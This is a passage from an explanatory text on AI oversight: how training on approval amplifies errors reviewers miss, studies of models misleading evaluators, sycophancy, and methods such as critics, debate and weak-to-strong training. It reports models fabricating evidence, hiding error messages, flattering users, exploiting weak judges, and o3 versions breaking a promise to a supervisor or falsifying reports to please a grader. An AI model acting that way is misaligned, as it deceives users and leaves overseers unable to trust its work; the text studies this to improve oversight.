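Reviewers' judgements can also change which errors an AI system makes in future. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those ratings. They then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If the housing manager gives a thumbs-up to a report with the wrong statistical model, and the developer trains on her rating, the next version becomes slightly more likely to make the same mistake.

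When AI is trained on reviewers' approval, the errors reviewers catch disappear faster than the ones they miss. Suppose a model makes 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones, and each round of training removes errors of each kind in proportion to how often reviewers catch them.

| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Total | Share caught |
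|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 50 | 100 | 55% |
| After one round | 5 | 40 | 45 | 28% |
| After two rounds | 0.5 | 32 | 32.5 | 21% |

After one round of training, reviewers catch 4.5 of the 5 obvious errors and 8 of the 40 subtle ones, or 12.5 of 45 in total. They are as good at spotting each kind as before, but most of the errors are now subtle ones, which they usually miss.

The share of errors caught falls because ordinary reviewers catch 90% of one kind but only 20% of the other. If experts who catch 90% of both kinds did the rating instead, 5 errors of each kind would remain, and ordinary reviewers would still catch 55% of those ten. Anything that helps raters notice subtle errors, such as an AI critic, would have a similar effect.

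The example also assumes that training replaces each error it removes with a correct answer. On that assumption, reviewers miss 45 errors before training and 32.5 after one round. If more than about 16 of the 55 removed errors were replaced by subtle ones, reviewers would miss more errors than they did before training. But training may also work better than the example suggests, because a model that learns to avoid obvious arithmetic slips may calculate more carefully in general and so make fewer subtle slips too.

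### When a wrong answer earns more approval than a correct one

In practice, training makes some answers more likely and others less likely. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version in which the new probability of each answer is proportional to:

old probability × e^(β × reward)

They prove that training makes a type of answer more common exactly when its average value of e^(β × reward) is higher than that of the other answers. Here β measures how strongly training pushes the model towards high rewards.

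As an invented example, suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time, makes an obvious error a quarter of the time and a subtle error the remaining quarter. The reward is the share of reviewers who approve the answer, which is 10% for the obvious error and 80% for the subtle one. The table shows how often the trained model makes the subtle error.

| | Before training | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 20 |
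|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers approve 90% of correct answers | 25% | 27% | 23% | 6% |
| Reviewers approve 70% of correct answers | 25% | 30% | 45% | 79% |

In the first row, subtle errors initially become slightly more common because they replace some obvious errors. With stronger training, correct answers replace nearly all the subtle errors because reviewers approve correct answers more often. In the second row, reviewers reject 30% of correct answers but only 20% of subtle errors, so stronger training makes the model worse.

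False alarms can do more harm in training than in ordinary review. A reviewer who rejects correct but unfamiliar work usually only wastes a colleague's time, but in training she teaches the model to avoid such work.

Shapira and colleagues applied their analysis to *sycophancy*, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, the reward model can learn that preference and training can strengthen it. The effect is small when a model almost always gives the same kind of answer, because training then has little variation to act on.

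Raters may also lack the evidence they need. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. If users assume that no message means the installation worked, training rewards the assistant for hiding failures. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, training on feedback from people who see only part of what happened produces a model that makes its work look better than it is, does worse work in order to make a good impression, or both. The housing manager is in a similar position when she rates a report whose code she can't follow.

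Even accurate rewards can reinforce a bad habit that often accompanies good answers. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a very small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Each question came with a suggested answer. When at least half of the suggestions in training were correct, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests.

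### The experiment by Wen and colleagues

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the main experiment with human reviewers. People judged answers on two tasks from models before and after RLHF.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could write and run tests. In both tasks, evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

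For the reading task, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programming task, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF | Increase |
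|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 points |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 points |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 points |

The share of wrong answers that evaluators caught fell from 59% to 35% for reading with the task-specific reward, and from 70% to 52% for programming. In both cases, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose by about 60% in relative terms. The paper's abstract gives these increases as 24.1% and 18.3%, but those figures are percentage points. The share of all outputs that evaluators approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the models were hardly more often correct.

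These rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. The drop therefore came from the wrong answers becoming more convincing, rather than from a change in which questions the model got wrong, such as RLHF fixing only the easy ones.

Before RLHF, the reading model's arguments sometimes supported one answer and then the other, and evaluators noticed. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and its made-up evidence was more believable. In one case, the evaluator cited fabricated statistics from the model's output, about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, as a reason to agree.

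The programs became harder to read after RLHF, so evaluators depended more on their own tests. On one problem, the program written before RLHF passed 58% of the full set of tests and the one written after passed 27%, but the later program passed every test the evaluator wrote.

### Was the experiment fair?

Three minutes is far too short to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) carefully. The evaluators may have been able to find many of the errors with more time, so the experiment doesn't isolate errors that were beyond their ability. Wen and colleagues also didn't compare more and less capable evaluators. But the time limits were the same before and after RLHF, so they cannot alone explain the increase. Evaluators didn't put in less effort either, since they used the full three minutes for both models on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the programs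 written after RLHF.

Wen and colleagues used small models that are far weaker than today's. If training can hardly make a model's answers more correct, it may make them more persuasive instead. When the models were rewarded for true correctness, their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused most of the effect.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found a more serious problem in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, an ICLR blog post. During training, the code for the reading task cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question, so the model answering the questions usually couldn't work out the right answer. The reward model never received the passage, so it couldn't check whether an answer was right.

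Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the passages and switched to a newer model that could handle longer texts. Training with the general reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas it had barely changed accuracy in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance.

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that limited information is a realistic feature of human evaluation. Many reviewers do have limited information, but this makes the experiment weak evidence about RLHF in general, though it is still decent evidence about training with a grader that cannot check the answer. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether evaluators would have caught a smaller share of the errors in the improved model's answers.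 They also did not retrain the programming model, though they found that the code had cut off about a third of the programming problems.

Other evidence suggests that approval can rise along with misleading content. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of responses with the top satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On questions meant to test political neutrality, vague, evasive wording became about 9.8% more common and empty rhetoric became about 6.1% more common.

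OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's account, explains that the update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". The ratings came from ordinary users judging answers to their own questions, and these users may have been easier to please than paid raters with instructions.

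### Length, references and fluency

Training on approval rewards whatever makes reviewers approve. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had three academic researchers evaluate answers from four chatbots over three rounds. The evaluators relied on length, the number of references, fluency and apparent completeness. They rarely objected to irrelevant material, and one complained that a clear and complete answer was too brief.

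Some questions in the last round were about things that did not exist. One chatbot, asked how a UNESCO charter on AI education had changed, correctly answered that there was no such charter, but then listed changes to it. None of the evaluators reported this contradiction. Long lists of references often led them to give higher ratings, even when the sources were poor.

The study is much too small to show how common these habits are, and it involved no training. But training a model on ratings like these would probably lead it to write longer answers with more references, without necessarily making them more accurate.

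### Models that learn what their grader wants

In the examples so far, training makes answers that earn approval more common, which doesn't require the model to have any information about who is grading it. A model that can predict what its grader rewards could also adapt to a new grader without training on that grader's scores.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one training run that included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents about what its automated grader rewarded. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

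Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete its programming task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version's behavior depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. The same was true in a test of whether the model would falsify a report. On neutral matters of coding style, later versions also tended to side more with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership, though the increase was weak or uncertain on some tests.

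This evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the grader was software, so it doesn't show that o3 learned to hide errors from human reviewers. It does weaken the assumption that a model makes the same errors whoever is checking. A model like the later version might be careful only with the parts of a report that it predicts the reviewer will check.

### Better output with a lower hit rate

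As with smoother machine translations, people who rely on the output can be better off even though reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors. In the worked example, the number of errors reviewers miss falls from 45 to 32.5.

The same could be true of the reading task. Chandna and colleagues' improved training reduced wrong answers from 51 to 28 in every 100. If the hit rate fell from 53% to 30%, as it did in Wen and colleagues' experiment with the general reward, evaluators would accept about 20 wrong answers per 100, down from about 24. They would accept only about 13 if the hit rate stayed at 53%. They would also catch far fewer wrong answers than before, about 8 per 100 instead of 27.

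A hit rate measured on one version of a model may therefore overstate the share of errors reviewers will catch in the next, especially if the developer trained the new version on ratings from similar reviewers. Approval rates can't show whether this has happened, because they rise both when a model makes fewer errors and when its errors are harder to see. To distinguish the two, someone has to check a sample of approved outputs against answers established in some other way, as Wen and colleagues did with the full set of programming tests.

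## AI critics and debate as help for weaker judges

If training makes a model produce whatever its reviewers approve of, better reviewing should lead to a better model. Researchers have therefore tried giving reviewers an AI assistant that criticises an output or argues about it. They call these methods *scalable oversight* because they hope the methods will still work when AI systems are more capable than the people supervising them.

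### Sandwiching

To test whether such help works, a researcher needs people who cannot judge an answer alone and a way to check their judgements. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed a method called *sandwiching*. The researcher picks a task at which an AI model is better than one group of people but worse than a group of experts. The less able group works with the model and tries to match the experts' judgements. The experts only score the result at the end.

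Cotra's main example was health advice. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had learned a lot from medical text but tended to imitate a random internet user instead of giving the best advice it could. In a sandwiching test, people without medical training would try to get good advice out of it, and doctors would grade the advice. One commenter doubted that this would go well and compared it to a business owner working with a lawyer on a contract. The owner knows what she wants and the lawyer knows the law, but even after centuries of such collaboration, an owner who also knows the law usually gets a much better contract.

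Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version that used answer keys instead of experts. People answered multiple-choice exam questions on specialised subjects, and questions about 5,000-word stories that they had five minutes to consult. They did both tasks with and without an AI chat assistant.

| Correct answers | Exam questions | Story questions |
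|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did better than people or the model alone, but this doesn't prove that they caught errors on questions they couldn't have answered correctly themselves. If people and the model made mistakes independently, at least one of them would be right on about 85% of the exam questions. People could therefore reach 75% largely by relying on themselves in subjects they knew and on the model elsewhere.

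The results come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person from each group who did too well alone for the test to make sense. Unlike reviewers at work, participants also learned the right answer after every question. Even so, they sometimes accepted confident false claims. When the four people's combined vote had the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right on 81% of exam questions and 88% of story questions.

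Participants got the most from the model by asking for things they could check. On the story questions, they asked it to quote the passage that contained the answer and then searched the story for the quotation. On the exam questions, they restarted the chat to see whether the model would give the same answer again.

### Critics, consultants and debaters

Researchers have also tried more structured kinds of help, which change what the judge has to do. Suppose the housing manager's report concludes that the subsidy reduced evictions.

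- A *critic* model reads the report and lists its faults. It might object that the families who applied for the subsidy were already less likely to be evicted. The manager has to decide whether each fault is real, and she still has to find whatever the critic missed.
- In *consultancy*, one AI system argues for one answer, and in many experiments she can question it. Researchers often make it argue for the wrong answer half the time. She then has to find the hole in a one-sided case.
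- In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and each tries to expose the other's mistakes. She has to decide which of them is right on the points they dispute.

Debate rests on the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Unlike an interactive proof, debate usually doesn't guarantee a limit on how often the judge will accept a false claim.

### Real and invented faults

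Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a model to criticise summaries of short texts. For some summaries, they had the writer include a flaw that was hard to notice. Reviewers then listed as many faults as they could find, with no time limit. Half of the reviewers also saw up to eight AI-written criticisms, which they could use, edit or ignore.

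Reviewers found the planted flaw 27% of the time without AI criticism and 45% with it. The share of reviewers' criticisms that the writers of the flawed summaries judged valid hardly changed, at 73% without the AI and 71% with it. But reviewers made more criticisms with the AI, so the number of mistaken ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. Every summary had a planted flaw, so the figures don't measure how often AI criticism would lead a reviewer to reject a sound summary.

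McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained a model called CriticGPT to find bugs in code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). In one example, a program was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "safedir", and it checked this by looking at how the file's path began. CriticGPT's critique was that files in another folder whose name began with "safedir" would also pass. Someone who has never programmed could follow that objection but probably would not have thought of it.

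Contractors planted subtle bugs in AI-written programs. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, then spent about 50 minutes reviewing each program. CriticGPT and an ordinary version of ChatGPT both caught many more of the planted bugs than these reviewers did. For errors that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one 63% of the time. But a person had already caught each of those errors, so they were probably easier to catch than average. McAleese and colleagues think the human reviewers did worse mainly because their reviews were shorter, and less because they lacked knowledge or the bugs were difficult.

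CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Longer critiques included more real bugs and more invented ones. When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments, they often deleted comments but less often added their own. Together, they and CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented ones. The contractors therefore helped mainly by rejecting false alarms, which requires knowing enough to recognize that a reported bug is not real.

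### Debates about a hidden text

Early experiments on debate gave the debaters a text that the judge could not see. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used story questions from the same collection as Bowman and colleagues. Two AI debaters read the story and argued for different answers, while the judge had only the question and what the debaters said. Debate made both human and AI judges more accurate, and making the debaters more persuasive raised accuracy further. In contrast, training that rewards persuasion had misled people when only one model argued.

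Part of that benefit may come from the debaters finding the relevant passage for the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can read the passage too.

*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) extended the tests to tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic, in which AI judges saw the same information as the debaters. On these tasks, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and did not consistently beat having the judge answer without help. It could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

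### Debates judged by people

The largest set of human experiments here is in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), by Carro, Mester and colleagues. In five experiments, 507 people recruited online judged claims about science and technology that most people know little about. Each person agreed not to look anything up, chose between two statements, saw AI arguments, and chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each had three turns of up to 100 words.

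For example, one pair of statements was about how the United States treated supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that it banned them, which held back an existing market. The false one was that it paid for exploratory research and then concluded they were not viable.

| What people did | Correct before | Correct at the end | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
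| Questioned a consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| Read a debate, then judged a related claim | 50.6% | 58.4% | No |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with other people | 52.0% | 62.2% | No |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with two AI models | 50.5% | 57.1% | No |
| Majority vote of three people | 43.1% | 62.5% | Yes |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | Yes |

People started at 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing, because Carro and colleagues deliberately chose samples in which about half the people held a false belief about the general topic, such as that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Someone who believes that will tend to pick the false statement about American policy. In the main debate experiment, the 45 people with a false general belief were right 20.0% of the time before the debate, and the other 47 were right 61.7% of the time. A group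 with fewer mistaken people would have started higher.

After the debate, the two groups were right 44.4% and 70.2% of the time. Across both groups, debate corrected 19 people, about a third of those who started out wrong, and misled 4, about a tenth of those who started out right.

Two in five judgements were still wrong after the debate. With 92 people, the true accuracy could plausibly be between about 47% and 68%, so the result doesn't establish that these judges ended up better than guessing. The result is stronger evidence that debate can weaken a false belief than that it makes someone a reliable judge.

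Consultancy made people much more confident but no more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, while confidence in the debate group rose from 58 to 68. The two groups' final scores, 53 right out of 92 and 39 out of 80, differ by an amount that chance could easily explain. The case for debate over consultancy therefore depends on how much each group improved, and the consultancy group started ten points higher.

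Carro and colleagues also tested whether reading a debate on one claim would help people judge another claim on the same topic. For instance, someone who read about the 1970s ban might then have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. People were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of debate carries over to related claims, because accuracy was almost the same on the claims people had read about. But the true difference could be as much as 13 to 15 points in either direction, so this is weak evidence.

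### Several judges

Carro and colleagues simulated the votes in these experiments. After the experiments, they formed 72 groups, each of three people who had read the same debate, and worked out how each group would have voted. In the weighted version, more confident people's votes counted for more.

The improvement over a single judge is about what we would expect if the judges' mistakes were unrelated. People were right about 59% of the time after a debate across the experiments that supplied the voters, so a majority of three such judges would be right about 63% of the time. Voting helps much less when the judges share a mistake. Groups in which most people began with a false general belief were right only 44.4% of the time after a debate, even with weighted votes.

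Discussion after the debate did not measurably improve accuracy. Groups of people were right 63.0% of the time before they talked and 62.2% afterwards, although their confidence rose from 66 to 71. An organisation with three reviewers would probably do better to collect their judgements separately than to hold a meeting.

Confidence was a better guide to accuracy here than it was among the programmers who judged assertions. Across the debate and group discussion experiments, people were right 61% of the time, and 75% of the time when their confidence after the debate was at least 85. Referring the less confident judgements to an expert would therefore remove many of the errors, but the expert would have to review 72% of all judgements, and the errors among the confident ones would remain.

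These debates were short, and the researchers wrote the statements without having experts in each field check them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, used claims about COVID-19. Its judges also saw only the AI systems' arguments, not the sources. According to Carro and colleagues, people gained less from debate in that study, though they also started out more accurate.

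### AI models as judges

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges. The table covers six of the judges they tested without first assigning them a belief.

| AI judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
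| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma, a very small model, were statistically significant. The five larger models still ended up far more accurate than the people. They had probably learned most of the facts in training, so debate could add little.

To create AI judges that started out wrong, Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold a true or false general belief. Debate significantly improved the judgments of two of the five larger models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4 moved further towards whichever belief it had been given. Some of these results may reflect how models follow instructions more than how they weigh arguments, since the instructions told them both to keep to a viewpoint and to revise it if the debate gave them good reason.

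Elasky and colleagues used tasks in which the judge could check the answer. A stronger model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution. A second copy of that model, the critic, agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this with consultancy, in which the judge heard only the proposer. They scored the judge with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well it identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones.

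| Debater → judge | Task | Problems the judge can solve alone | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge did its own checking in debates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 → Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 29% | +15.7 points | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro → Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 13% | +14.0 | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B → Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 65% | +14.0 | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B → gpt-oss-20B | Code | 59% | +1.4 | 31% |
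| Qwen3.5-35B → Qwen3-4B | Code | 52% | −0.2 | 53% |

The last column covers only correct verdicts. The first three gains were statistically significant, though the one for the larger Qwen pair shrank to 7.3 points when Elasky and colleagues gave the judge simpler instructions. In these three pairs, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected correct answers about as often as before, so they had become better at telling the two apart and not just more likely to reject answers in general.

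In these pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tested the critic's objections. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge often just summarised what the critic had said. With only five pairs, it is hard to separate the effect of these differences from that of the models' general ability.

On these tasks, a single independent critique produced nearly all the benefit of a full debate. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later rounds of argument, judges in the three successful pairs gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time.

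### Why the two studies differ

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. A judge can test a program on a new input, or a proposed rule on a puzzle's examples. But the judges in Carro and colleagues' experiments had no source to check, so they had to rely on their own knowledge and on which argument sounded better.

The judges also differed in how much a debate could help them. Carro and colleagues' larger AI models already knew most of the answers, but many of the people in the same experiments held false beliefs that a debate could correct. Elasky and colleagues' judges could solve only 13% to 65% of the problems.

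Whether debate appears to help also depends on the baseline. Carro and colleagues mainly asked whether judges improved on their own first answers, while Elasky and colleagues asked whether debate beat consultancy. For Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 85% to 79% with debate and from 84% to 77% with consultancy. On those figures, debate looks slightly better than consultancy but worse than no help. In Elasky and colleagues' three successful pairs, debate beat both consultancy and the judge alone.

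The debaters' instructions also differed. Carro and colleagues always assigned one debater to argue for the false statement, so the judge had to resist a capable model, whereas Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with a correct solution.

### When the debaters are much stronger

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how success depends on the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees. All the players were AI models. They rated the models on the Elo scale, which comes from chess:

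probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) ÷ 400))

Engels and colleagues measured general ability with Elo scores from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers. They then calculated separate Elo scores for how well each model judged and how well it debated. In the Elo system, a player 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven.

On questions that invite common misconceptions, models with more general ability were better judges but no better at winning debates. This is encouraging because it suggests that more capable debaters are not automatically more misleading. However, these models were only instructed to debate, not trained to. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which models trained through debate with a weaker AI judge learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses, even though accuracy in mathematics improved.

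Engels and colleagues estimated that debate succeeds 51.7% of the time when the judge is 400 points weaker than the debaters in general ability. A judge who picks a side at random succeeds 50% of the time, so debate gave almost no useful oversight at that gap. The estimate already allows for several steps, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one that then checks the next. Debate's rate is higher than the 10.0% for finding malicious code hidden in a program only because guessing almost never works in that game. In all the games they studied, success generally fell as the gap widened.

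These numbers do not apply directly to people, who have no comparable score, but they suggest that debate may help reviewers judge one model and not a much stronger one.

### What the judge must still be able to do

Debate works only if the argument reaches a point that the judge can settle. In the debate on supersonic flight, one side mentioned that Concorde, a supersonic passenger jet, began commercial service in 1976. A judge who remembers Concorde can reject the claim that such aircraft never worked, even without knowing anything about American aviation policy, but a judge who has never heard of it can only choose between two confident accounts.

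The judge also has to check each argument. A human judge needs time to open the file, run the example or find the quoted passage. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing beforehand whether the critic is better than the judge at that kind of task, and whether the judge actually checks the critic's claims. An organisation could run these tests on outputs whose errors it already knows.

If a critic objects that applicants for the subsidy were already at lower risk, the manager can check the application records to see whether those applicants had fewer rent arrears, which she might never have thought to do otherwise. The AI system that wrote the report may reply that its model already adjusts for arrears, and the critic may answer that the adjustment is inadequate. The dispute is then about statistics again, and more rounds of argument won't help her settle it.

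## Training a stronger model on a weaker supervisor's labels

Critics and debate help only with points that the reviewer can settle for herself. Developers can instead train a stronger model on examples she has labelled, knowing that many of her labels will be wrong but hoping the model will learn the task she had in mind and not her mistakes. If the model then does better than she does, researchers call this *weak-to-strong generalization*.

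A model can do better than the labels it was trained on, and the usual explanation is that a large model has already learned a great deal from its original training text. Suppose the housing manager labels 1,000 AI-written reports as sound or flawed. A model trained on thousands of statistics papers may already be able to tell good analyses from bad ones, just as it can tell long reports from short ones. Her labels then only have to indicate which distinction she wants. She doesn't have to catch every error, because the trained model would do the reviewing.

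### The 2023 experiment

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested the idea at OpenAI with a small model in place of the human supervisor. For each task, they took three steps:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. Its accuracy is the weak score.
2. They trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels, including the wrong ones. Its accuracy is the weak-to-strong score.
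3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, an estimate of the best the larger model can do.

They then calculated the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) ÷ (strong ceiling − weak score)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is (75 − 60) ÷ (90 − 60) = 50%. A student that reproduced all its supervisor's mistakes would have a PGR of zero. Many errors can remain even when the PGR is high. With the same supervisor and ceiling, a student with a PGR of 80% would still get 16% of answers wrong.

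| Task | PGR with ordinary training | PGR with the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no language tasks (22 datasets) | Over 20% with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the models were closer in size | Higher, mainly for large students |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10% | 30–40% |

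The best method for the language tasks rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. For chess, Burns and colleagues used a chain in which each model trained a slightly larger one. The 30–40% result for preferences depended on stopping training at the best moment, which they found using correct labels that a developer who needs a weak supervisor would not have.

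These models are far weaker than today's, but the poor result on predicting human preferences is still a concern because RLHF uses such predictions as its reward.

The method can work with human supervisors only if their labels are better than chance and their errors don't follow a pattern the stronger model can learn. The stronger model must also already represent the intended task.

### Random and systematic errors

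Two equally accurate supervisors can produce very different students. Suppose 800 of the manager's 1,000 reports are sound, and the other 200 share the flaw of ignoring that families who applied for the subsidy were already less likely to be evicted. One supervisor mislabels a random fifth of the sound reports and a random fifth of the flawed ones. Another never notices the flaw and labels every report as sound.

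| | Random errors | Systematic errors |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed reports labelled flawed | 160 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Sound reports labelled sound | 640 of 800 | 800 of 800 |
| Accuracy of the labels | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy of a student that learns the usual label for each kind | 100% | 80% |

If the errors are random, nothing in a report predicts whether its label is wrong, so the simple rule that best fits the labels is the correct one. A majority of nine labels for similar reports is right about 98% of the time. If the errors are systematic, the rule that fits best is that the flaw is acceptable, and more labels only add support for that rule. If the ceiling is 100%, the PGR is 100% with random errors and zero with systematic ones.

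Burns and colleagues changed some correct labels to wrong ones, matching a weak model's error rate in each test. Student models trained on randomly changed labels became much more accurate than the labels. When the wrong labels were all on the longest examples, students learned the errors much faster than when they were random.

Human reviewers often resemble the second supervisor. Museum visitors who knew some Spanish noticed odd English but not changes of meaning, and all twelve teaching experts missed that the copying of DNA was in the wrong place. Hiring more reviewers with the same knowledge gaps would not average out these errors.

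Many real errors are partly random and partly systematic. Given enough examples, a student learns the label its supervisor uses most often, so it will learn to reject a kind of flaw that the supervisor catches 60% of the time and to accept one that the supervisor catches 40% of the time. The programmers who judged AI-written assertions approved 51% of the incorrect ones and 74% of the correct ones, so they labeled most of both groups "correct". A student that learned these approval rates could still rank incorrect assertions below correct ones, but the developer would need some trusted answers to choose the cutoff.

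### How a student can learn what its supervisor missed

A student can sometimes learn to use evidence that its supervisor cannot. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, prove this for simple image-recognition networks. In their model, an image may contain an easy clue, a hard clue or both. In a picture of a dog, the face might be the easy clue and the tail the hard one. The weak network can use only faces, so it does no better than chance on images with only a tail. But when an image contains both clues, the weak network usually labels it correctly from the face, and the student learns from these images that tails also indicate dogs. The student can then recognise a dog from the tail alone, if enough training images contained both clues.

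Something similar could happen with the manager's labels. Suppose 100 reports use an unsuitable statistical model, and 60 of them also contain absurd results. She rejects those 60 because of the results and approves the other 40, whose results look sensible. The student might learn from the rejections that the unsuitable model is a bad sign too, but "reject unsuitable models" fits only 60 of her 100 labels, while "reject absurd results" fits all of them. The weak network doesn't create this problem because its labels on hard cases are random rather than consistently wrong.

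Too much training can also undo the gain. In Oh and colleagues' experiments with plentiful data, the student surpassed its supervisor early on but fell back to about the supervisor's level when training continued until it fitted every label. Burns and colleagues found a milder effect in predicting preferences, where the accuracy of students much larger than their supervisors often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data.

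The student has to disagree with some of the supervisor's labels to improve on them. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) shows that, in a simplified setting, the student's gain over the supervisor can be measured by how much its predictions differ from the supervisor's labels. Collecting more labels can therefore eliminate the gain. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) proves that, in a form of linear regression, the student beats the supervisor only when the number of labels falls within an intermediate range. With too few labels, the student learns too little about the task, and with too many, it inherits the supervisor's errors.

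### Choosing between supervisors

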